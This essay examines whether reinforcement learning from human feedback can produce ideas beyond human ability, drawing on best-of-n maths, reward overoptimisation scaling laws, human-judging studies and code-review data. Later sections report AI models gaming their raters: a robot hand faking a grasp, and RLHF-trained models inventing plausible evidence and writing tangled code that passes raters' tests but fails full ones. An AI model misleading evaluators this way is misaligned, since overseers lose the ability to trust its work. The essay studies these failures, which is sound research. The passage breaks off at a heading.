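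On this bell curve, a 1-in-10,000 idea is about 3.7 standard deviations above average. A batch of 10,000 outputs contains at least one that good 63% of the time, but a rater with r = 0.5 keeps one only about 2% of the time. She usually keeps an output of a quality that the model reaches unaided in about 1 output in 37.

### When the highest ratings are mistakes

If a rating is the answer's quality plus an error, a bell curve may understate how often that error is very large. Very large errors are extremely rare when errors are light-tailed, as they are in a bell curve. Heavy-tailed errors are occasionally enormous, as movements in financial markets are. When errors are heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation of an extremely high rating is a very large error.

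Suppose ratings are perfect except that 1 output in 1,000 contains something that adds a huge random amount to its rating, whatever its quality. A batch of 100 outputs probably contains no such output, and picking the top-rated one improves quality by about 2.3 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 outputs, the average gain drops to about 1.2. With 10,000 it is almost nothing, because the top-rated output is nearly always one with a faulty rating.

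Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. If errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail, then as the required rating rises, the average quality of the outputs that meet it falls back to the average for all outputs. If errors are independent but light-tailed enough, and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps growing. They also showed that the penalty RLHF uses to keep a model near its starting point doesn't solve the problem, because with heavy-tailed errors a model can get an enormous reward while barely differing from the starting model and being no better.

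The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, which is encouraging. But their favorable results assume that errors are unrelated to quality, which they think is false in practice.

Dependence between errors and quality can do the damage even without heavy tails. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the top-scoring right answer and the top-scoring wrong one. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. For bell-shaped scores, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

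n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If right answers lead by one point and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, this happens at around 260 outputs. Scores may well vary more for far-fetched ideas than for sensible ones, because raters disagree about them more.

It is less clear how often this happens with real reward models. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 outputs, about half of best-of-n choices come from the top 1% of scores, so a reward model that is accurate on average can still choose badly if it misjudges the answers it scores highest. They looked for falls in quality across 65 combinations of task and reward model and found few, all in code generation, but that data had only 32 answers per prompt. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, they showed one reward model the answers to mathematics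 problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked at 4 outputs and had dropped six percentage points by 256. They warn against assuming that quality will keep rising beyond the number of outputs tested.

### How far selection moves a model

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, because an output can be selected only if it is among the n sampled. The same limit applies to ideas. If an idea appears in 1 in 10,000 outputs, selecting the best of 100 can raise its chance of appearing to at most 1 in 100, even with perfect ratings.

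Researchers usually measure the overall change by the divergence from the base model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). It is the average, over the outputs kept, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become, which is also what the RLHF penalty limits. The usual formula for best-of-n is

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.2 for n = 10,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is an upper limit, though many papers had treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when the model rarely repeats an output. But if a model has only two equally likely answers, one better than the other, selection can at most make the better one certain. The divergence then never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

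They also showed that best-of-n beats a single output from the base model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, even when the same judge does both the selecting and the comparing. Best-of-6 can therefore win up to 86% of comparisons, about the share that InstructGPT won against GPT-3. This means a large majority of raters can prefer a new model even if its outputs are no better than the best of six from the old one.

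### Repeating the selection

Training can go further than a single selection because it changes what the model produces next time. Developers could train a model until its ordinary outputs match the best of n from the original, then select the best of n from the new model. *BOND* (2024) points out that this is equivalent to selecting the best of n² from the original, and that M rounds are equivalent to selecting the best of n^M. Seven rounds with four outputs each are therefore equivalent to selecting the best of 16,384. If ratings were perfect and each round of training copied the selection exactly, an idea that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in an output from the original model would then appear in about 80% of outputs.

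Neither condition holds. If ratings have heavy-tailed errors, seven rounds of selecting from four outputs do the same damage as selecting once from 16,384, and *BOND* warns that too much selection makes a model worse. Training also uses only sampled outputs. Four samples will almost never include a 1-in-10,000 idea, so the first round can favour it only by rewarding something similar.

Training on human ratings can lead a model to regularly produce an idea that an earlier version almost never produced, if the idea has parts. Suppose the idea takes four unusual steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance, so that all four appear together in 1 output out of 10,000. If raters reward the steps when they appear separately, and training raises the chance of each to 1 in 2, the model will take all four in 1 output out of 16. This works only if raters see some value in each step without the others.

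A clear early demonstration came from video games. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) gave a learner recordings of poor play, ranked from worst to best, but not the game score. The learner fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained on it. It beat the best recording in seven of eight Atari games, and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, the best recording scored 32 and the learner averaged 221. But the learner scored nothing in Hero, and in Pong it learned to favor long games without a clear win or loss.

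Most of the recordings came from half-trained programs, and they were ranked by their true scores. When Brown and colleagues used crowd workers' comparisons instead, which were right between 63% and 88% of the time, the learner still beat the best recording in five of the eight games. The workers had not compared any play as good as the learner's, so the reward model had to extrapolate from their judgements to better play. Games suit this well, because what separates bad play from mediocre play, such as surviving longer, often separates mediocre play from good play too. This is less obviously true of research ideas, where what separates a dull idea from a decent one may not separate a decent one from a great one.

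Thomas Scialom, who worked on Meta's Llama 2 language model, saw something similar in chatbots. He said on the podcast Latent Space that he had planned to spend much of a multimillion-dollar budget on answers written by people. A few weeks in, an evaluation showed that the model's answers were usually better than the annotators' own, and he concluded that preferences between answers were worth more. He reasoned that a model trained to imitate doctors copies their occasional bad diagnoses, while a doctor who compares two diagnoses can reject the bad one. Training on such choices removes the worst answers and moves the rest towards the best. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023), the host summarised the result as outputs of "excellent, often superhuman quality".

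A model can do better than its annotators without exceeding human ability. As with InstructGPT, an annotator with more time might have matched the model. Removing mistakes makes a model perform consistently at the level of a good doctor on a good day. To go beyond that, it needs outputs that are better than any doctor's.

### Whether training adds anything new

Several studies have tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They use problems with checkable answers, so errors by human raters don't affect the results. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after training by giving each many tries per problem. The trained models did better with one try, but the originals matched or beat them when given many. The paper concluded that the trained models' lines of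 reasoning were already present in the originals.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested this on 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. Before training, the model solved all 29 within 64 tries. The paper also found that short training mostly taught the model to format its answers properly, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, a modest gain in reasoning.

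The simplest explanation is that training has nothing to reinforce on problems the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and adds that training can narrow the range of a model's outputs until some rare correct solutions disappear. That loss is a particular worry for anyone who hopes to find unusual ideas.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a counterexample, a family of puzzles that the starting model never fully solved in 128 tries each. After training in stages, it solved all of them. Failing 128 times doesn't prove that the starting model's chance of solving any one puzzle was zero, since a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance would still fail all 128 tries 88% of the time. But failing on every puzzle suggests that the chance was tiny.

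Training can therefore take a model well beyond what it normally produces if the model earns rewards for intermediate progress. Puzzles make this possible because they can be arranged from easy to hard, and a program can check each one. For a superhuman research idea, a rater would have to recognise early, incomplete versions as progress towards something she could not have thought of herself.

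## How well people recognise work better than their own

People often judge work that is better than they could produce, and researchers have tested how well they do it. The simplest evidence comes from work that nobody has shaped to fool the judge, and the earliest experiments of this kind with human feedback were encouraging.

### Early successes

The best-known case is still the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot in 2017. The robot, Hopper, is a single jointed leg that began by moving at random. A person chose between pairs of clips of its movement 900 times, which took less than an hour, and Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again. It practised for about 70 hours of simulated time in that period, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers used 800 choices to teach another robot to move forward on one leg, and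 about 1,300 to teach a program to keep level with other cars in a racing game that normally rewards overtaking.

The backflip suited human feedback because the raters knew what one looks like and could see everything that mattered on the screen. OpenAI's staff spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips. It worked, but the resulting backflip was much less elegant than the one trained with human feedback.

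The researchers judged the backflip themselves, but contractors made most of the human choices on eight standard robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues compared these choices with ones computed from the true score. Depending on the task, human choices ranged from half as useful for training to equally useful, except in one task where they were more useful, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour a robot that stood upright. The method failed in the game Q*bert, where the program never got past the first level on human feedback. The researchers suspected that short clips of that game were confusing to judge.

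OpenAI warned that training on human feedback is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two simulated robots learned better from an expert's feedback than from novices' feedback. This is weak evidence, because the expert was one of the researchers and gave feedback for only one run of each experiment.

The reward used in training also has to capture what a person recognises. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught the Hopper robot to do double backflips from 300 comparisons, using a reward model that took the preceding movement into account. Anyone can count two rotations, but an older reward model that scored each moment separately had no way to detect them, and the robot trained on it never learned the double backflip.

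*Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with the short summaries that the posters had written themselves. Raters preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters, the figure was 43%. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which raters liked, and adjusting for length reduced their lead by about five percentage points.

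The researchers trained the raters on a shared set of examples, explained why they disagreed with some of the raters' choices, and kept only raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Before seeing the original post, each rater wrote down what the summary alone seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once you know the story. Raters could then check the summary against the post almost line by line. So the summaries belong in grade one, but they are hardly superhuman. Most raters could probably have written something better than the poster's own closing summary in a few minutes.

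### Refrigerators, keyboards and outsourced code

Leike uses everyday examples, such as smartphones and sport, to argue that judging is easier than producing throughout ordinary life. Christiano similarly says, in the discussion under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, that he can tell a piece of software is useful to him more easily than he could write it. John Wentworth thinks these examples count only the qualities that are easy to see. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers the keyboard, monitor, desk and refrigerator in his house. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it deeply, he would usually find that it was bad in some way he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix.

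Wentworth gives the example of a sore neck. Many times he has sat at a desk for hours and only later worked out that the chair and screen forced his head to an awkward angle. He had adjusted without thinking, and the pain came so late that its cause wasn't obvious. Because buyers don't notice such flaws in the shop, manufacturers have little reason to spend money removing them. Manufacturers often know about the flaws, though. Wentworth says most of the software engineers he knows at large technology companies will happily explain at length what is wrong with their own products.

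If he is right, ratings from ordinary buyers improve the qualities those buyers notice and do little for the rest. The same would be true of RLHF. Raters who prefer the clearer of two research proposals will get clearer proposals, whether or not the sample sizes make sense.

Wentworth's other examples are harder still:

- A contractor sends back a large block of C code. The customer wants to know that it does what he wants and has no security holes. Stating what he wants precisely enough for a program to check would be at least as much work as writing the code.
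- A hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product, which fails on launch. The worker who made one connector cannot tell, even afterwards, whether he did his job properly.
- An AI system hands him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him, given his long-term values. He cannot check it, because he doesn't know those values well enough to tell whether the proof starts from the right assumptions.

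Several commenters thought Wentworth was missing the obvious. One pointed out that checking whether a chair is comfortable is easier than making one, and that a person can tell that a pepper grinder works without knowing how to build it. Christiano did not reply there, but Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind who shares much of his view, did. Shah objected that he and Christiano defend the claim that checking is easier than producing, while Wentworth had attacked the claim that checking is easy. Shah said he didn't much care whether his refrigerator had flaws he had missed, unless making a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

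Shah seems right on the narrow claim that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Buyers who overlook a refrigerator's bad hinge would not do better by building the refrigerator themselves. But the argument that human feedback can lead to ideas beyond human ability needs more than this. When good ideas are rare, the share of bad ones that a rater approves matters far more than how much better she is at judging ideas than at having them.

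Christiano's allies don't think all checking is easy either. One commenter, who disagreed with Wentworth's description of Christiano, said that Christiano thinks hiring is hard because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job. This seems to conflict with Leike's use of employee assessment as an example of easy evaluation.

A more useful comment described how, within a single job, checking can be easier or harder than producing. If a colleague writes the next few lines of the commenter's program, the commenter is lost and would rather have written them himself. If the colleague builds a complete feature, the commenter can review it much faster than he could have built it. He often can't say whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the plan for the whole project, and he would want to decide for himself whether the project is right for the company. In this account,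 checking is easiest for finished pieces with a clear purpose. Individual steps and questions of strategy are harder to check because they depend too much on the plan around them.

Wentworth's fallback position is that qualities which are easy to check are easy to outsource, so the ones that are hard to check become the bottleneck. He cares most about cases where missing one hidden problem is fatal, such as an AI system deceiving its operators. The harm from an overlooked flaw in a research idea varies more. A flaw in a new battery chemistry may only make the battery a bit worse, while one in a new drug may kill people.

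Many of the flaws he describes belong to grade two. Once somebody points out the angle of the screen, its owner can immediately see the problem without being an ergonomist. He hadn't noticed it because he had no reason to look. The refrigerator chosen for his long-term values is closer to grade three, since no expert can tell him what he ought to have wanted.

### Judges who lack the skill

Pointing something out sometimes doesn't help, because the judge can't understand it. Justin Kruger and David Dunning looked for this in a 1999 paper, *Unskilled and Unaware of It*. The paper is famous for finding that people who did worst on tests of humour, grammar and logic thought they had done better than average. In a less famous follow-up, the researchers had people mark each other's work.

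In "Unskilled and Unaware of It" (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave Cornell students a grammar test and, some weeks later, invited back 17 from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top. Each marked five other students' tests, chosen to cover the range of scores, so most of the tests the weak students marked were better than their own. On average, a strong student's marks had a correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for a weak student's. After marking the tests, the strong students raised their opinion of themselves, but the weak students did not lower theirs, even though they had seen several better tests.

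These correlations show how much rater skill could matter in best-of-n selection. If quality and ratings follow the bell curves described earlier, a rater with a correlation of 0.66 who picks from 10 outputs gains about one standard deviation of quality. A rater with a correlation of 0.37 needs about 200 outputs for the same gain. The experiment had only 36 students, each marking five tests, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

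Other psychologists have disputed the more famous finding, the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which weak performers overestimate themselves. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that regression to the mean and people's general tendency to think themselves above average would produce most of it. Test scores depend partly on luck, and many of the lowest scorers were unlucky, so their self-estimates look too high even if they judge their ability as accurately as everyone else does. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared about 900 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test scores, using methods meant to avoid this problem, and found little sign of the effect. But in 2021 Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths ran larger experiments on grammar and logic, and their results favoured a version of the original explanation, in which weak performers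 are worse at telling whether a given answer is right.

None of this bears directly on how well people mark others' work. The marking result is still plausible, because spotting a grammar mistake takes the same knowledge as avoiding one. Backflips are different, because people can judge one by watching, even if they lack the strength to do it. People seem to judge far above their own level mainly when the result is visible to someone who could not have done the work. A research idea is often more like grammar, because its quality lies in the reasoning, and a rater has to go through that reasoning to see it.

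### Go and chess

Go and chess allow a clean test, because programs now play both much better than any person and the winner of a game is not in dispute. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and early in a game they mostly keep to the third and fourth lines from the edge. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line, next to one of Lee's. Conventional thinking was that this gave Lee too much territory along the side.

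In March 2016, AlphaGo played move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was commentating in English, called the move very strange and couldn't say whether it was good or bad. His fellow commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to answer it. European champion Fan Hui, who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, told Wired "It's not a human move", and after some thought decided it was beautiful. DeepMind said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000.

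Lee Sedol resigned the second game of his match against AlphaGo after 211 moves, but one win is poor evidence that any single move was good, because AlphaGo might have won in spite of it. AlphaGo's 4–1 win in the match persuaded people to give its odd moves the benefit of the doubt. Yet in the fourth game, after a brilliant move by Lee, AlphaGo again played moves that baffled the commentators, and these were blunders that lost it the game. Someone looking only at the board might not be able to tell whether a superhuman player's strange move is good or a blunder.

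Move 37 therefore belongs in grade two. When AlphaGo played it, some of the best judges alive could not rate it with any confidence without seeing the rest of the game. Playing out a game of Go takes little effort and the winner is not in dispute, which is why AlphaGo could learn such moves. It trained partly by playing against itself and learning from who won.

The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* describes Andrej Karpathy's thought experiment in which DeepMind trains AlphaGo the way developers train chatbots. People would compare pairs of Go positions and choose the one they preferred. A reward model would learn to imitate their "vibe check" from about 100,000 such choices, and AlphaGo would then learn to reach positions the model scored highly. Karpathy thinks this would mislead AlphaGo, and the reactions to Move 37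 support him. If professionals had compared the position after that move with the position after a conventional one, most would probably have chosen the conventional one, and training would have made Move 37 rarer than 1 in 10,000.

Chess suggests that he may be a little too pessimistic. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by a formula that engineers had tuned with a grandmaster's help. The formula judged a position no better than a good player would. But the computer could examine up to 200 million positions a second, so it applied the formula many moves ahead, when a strange sacrifice had already won a piece and the position was easy to judge. Human judgement can be enough for superhuman play if a machine can work out the consequences and show people, or a model of them, a position that is simple to judge. This works in chess because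 the rules determine exactly what follows from each move. Nobody can compute the consequences of most research ideas in this way.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, first released in 2023, Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tested whether the best human chess players could understand superhuman ideas once they had seen them. The ideas came from AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing itself. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from worse ones, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and then choose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also dropped concepts already well represented in human games.

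Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves in those positions, with the lines it had calculated. Finally they tried new positions that used the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set.

This is probably the best evidence that people can take in an idea they would not have found unaided, but the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's lines. The researchers counted an answer as right when it matched AlphaZero's. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero is so much stronger, but it means the players were learning from an authority they already had reason to trust. For grandmasters, these concepts belong in grade two, with the calculated lines as the help. The study did not test concepts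 in grade three, because the researchers had discarded any that a weaker player could not learn. A club player might follow hardly any of the same lines, though she could still see AlphaZero win.

### What checking costs when there is more to check

Even when people can judge work, doing so takes time, and AI has greatly increased the amount of work to be judged. This is clearest at software companies. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague traditionally reads it before it is added.

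*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered staff to double output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The company's total rose 3.1-fold because more people were also submitting them. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

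| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

On these figures, the number of changes a month that went without any human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful checking and to have approved anything beyond it without much scrutiny.

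Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After one of their AI-written changes went in, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If unreviewed code had been breaking things more often, and the problems had appeared quickly, both figures should have risen. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it suggests that much of the old reviewing may not have caught many problems.

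The revert rate doesn't show that the code was as good as before. He and colleagues point out that it leaves out defects that nobody undoes, outages, and code that has become harder to maintain. The changes the company labelled as AI-written may also have been the safer ones. As with Wentworth's keyboard, somebody has to notice a fault before they can fix it, so if reviewers read less, the revert rate could fall because they find fewer faults. The steepest rise in AI-written code came in the last few months of the study, too late for slow problems to appear.

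Human reviewers did not simply approve AI-written code changes when they looked at them. Allowing for size, the AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance. They did not need more rounds of revision. Reviewers apparently spent longer working out what the code did, then mostly accepted it. The researchers note that the AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways they didn't measure.

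Public code shows a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, a share that barely moved after early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI. But by June 2026, reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes than they had on changes in early 2024, before traces of AI appeared. On the other changes they wrote 54% fewer, so human authors were getting less scrutiny too.

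Reviewers are turning to AI to keep up. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review. Between 13% and 23%, depending on the kind of use, let it post review comments without a person involved. Most also said they check whether the AI's comments are valid, which adds a step to the review.

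The form of the work also makes it harder to judge. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, show that AI agents fix a given bug with longer changes than the reference solutions, even when the fix is correct, and that longer changes are harder to verify. Reviewers usually rely on tests to avoid reading all the code. But developers seldom write tests before asking an AI for code, and when the same AI writes both, passing the tests is not independent evidence that the code is correct. The reviewer then has to read the tests too, to check whether they capture what she wanted.

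Skill matters here, as it did for the grammar students. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains from AI and the most trouble reviewing what it wrote.

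## What happens when a model is trained against its raters

RLHF trains a model to impress its raters, unlike the program that played move 37, which had learned to win at Go rather than to impress the commentators who puzzled over the move. RLHF therefore changes the rater's task, because after training the rater no longer sees an ordinary sample of good and bad work.

Suppose a rater approves 5% of a model's wrong answers. Those answers earn the same reward as right ones, so training makes them more common and makes the 95% she catches rarer. If training multiplies the probability of each approved answer by 20 relative to each rejected one, her false positive rate rises from 5% to about 50%, even though she is as careful as before.

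### Fooling the reward model and fooling the person

A model can earn reward it doesn't deserve by exploiting mistakes made by the reward model or by the human rater. Mistakes in the reward model are usually easy to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) mentions a summariser trained on ROUGE, an automatic score that counts words shared with a reference summary. The summariser scored well, but anyone who read a few of its summaries could see that they were barely readable.

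Raters' own mistakes are harder to notice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would still have rewarded this, and showing the same raters more clips would not have helped.

Fooling the person is also harder for the model. In training it gets scores only from the reward model, and a trick that raises those scores may not work on people. But the reward model was trained on people's ratings and may share their weaknesses. If raters trust confident prose, the reward model will score it highly, and a model that learns to write it will probably get high ratings from people too.

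### How much optimisation a reward model can take

Goodhart's law is the general problem that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues wanted to see how quickly this happens in RLHF, but that took far more human ratings than they could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. The researchers then optimised answers against the small models and checked them with the large one.

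They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the divergence that the RLHF penalty limits. For best-of-n, true quality followed

R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the gain in true quality over the starting model, measured in standard deviations. α sets how much quality the model gains per unit of distance early on, and β sets how fast that rate falls as the distance grows. The researchers fitted both numbers to the data, and they differ between the two methods.

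The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. Here is what it gives for the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| Outputs drawn | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |

Best-of-n overshoots slowly because d depends on the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning can go much further, since each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula implies an infinitely steep rise at the starting point, so it can't be right very close to there, but it fitted well elsewhere. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted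 the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think α and β reflect different failures. If the reward model's score is true quality plus random noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for lucky noise, which makes α smaller than the score would suggest. Such noise never makes true quality fall, so they attribute most of the fall, and therefore most of β, to answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data, it may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing.

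Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality.

Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model where the quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve, they prove that the gain can't exceed

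σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the divergence that training allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. With plenty of data, the gain grows with the square root of K, as in Gao's early rise. With too little data, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM).

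The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain achieved, even when noise had flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log M itself fitted about as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape. If the bound is right, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take roughly 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons.

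These experiments treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition, so they left out the possibility of a rater being fooled. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their experiments, because real raters also choose options that only appear to match what they want.

### Whether trained models mislead people

Wen and colleagues tested real people to find out whether ordinary RLHF would produce misleading models by accident. Earlier studies had mostly built such models on purpose, with rigged rewards or instructions to deceive. Wen and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of the unintended case.

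They chose two tasks where they could establish the right answer independently. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote short Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed all their tests, of which there were 34 on average. The models had 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they trained one model against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgements of code to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

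Then 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The reading task paid $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and the programming task paid from $1 to $9, depending also on confidence. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

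| | Reading, reward from task judgements | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. On the reading task with the task-based reward, raters' judgments ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The last row compares questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the difference. Most individual raters got worse, but not because they put in less effort. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

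The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsense. The trained model invented plausible statistics, picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading it and relied on their own tests, which it tended to pass. One of its programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the rater's first test. The trained programming model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

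Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. The answers got better, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests the flawed reward caused most of the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with the flawed reward.

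The most serious challenge to these results is about whether the training was typical. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the passages, so it couldn't tell whether answers were correct, and the model being trained could only learn to sound right. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

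Chandna and colleagues repaired the Chatbot Arena version of the reading experiment. They gave the full passage to the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read passages that long, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they put the shortened passages back but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved but didn't fall.

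The original researchers replied that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates a rater with no time to check a long article. This is a weak defence for questions about a story, since developers can include the story. Chandna and colleagues are probably right that the published numbers exaggerate what a careful developer would get on such questions. But they repaired only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the 28% of answers that were still wrong would have been.

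The two groups' results agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Training produced correct answers when the reward could detect correctness and persuasive ones when it couldn't. A rater may lack what she needs to check a superhuman idea, and changing the training configuration wouldn't fix that. For such ideas, the broken setup may be the more realistic one.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

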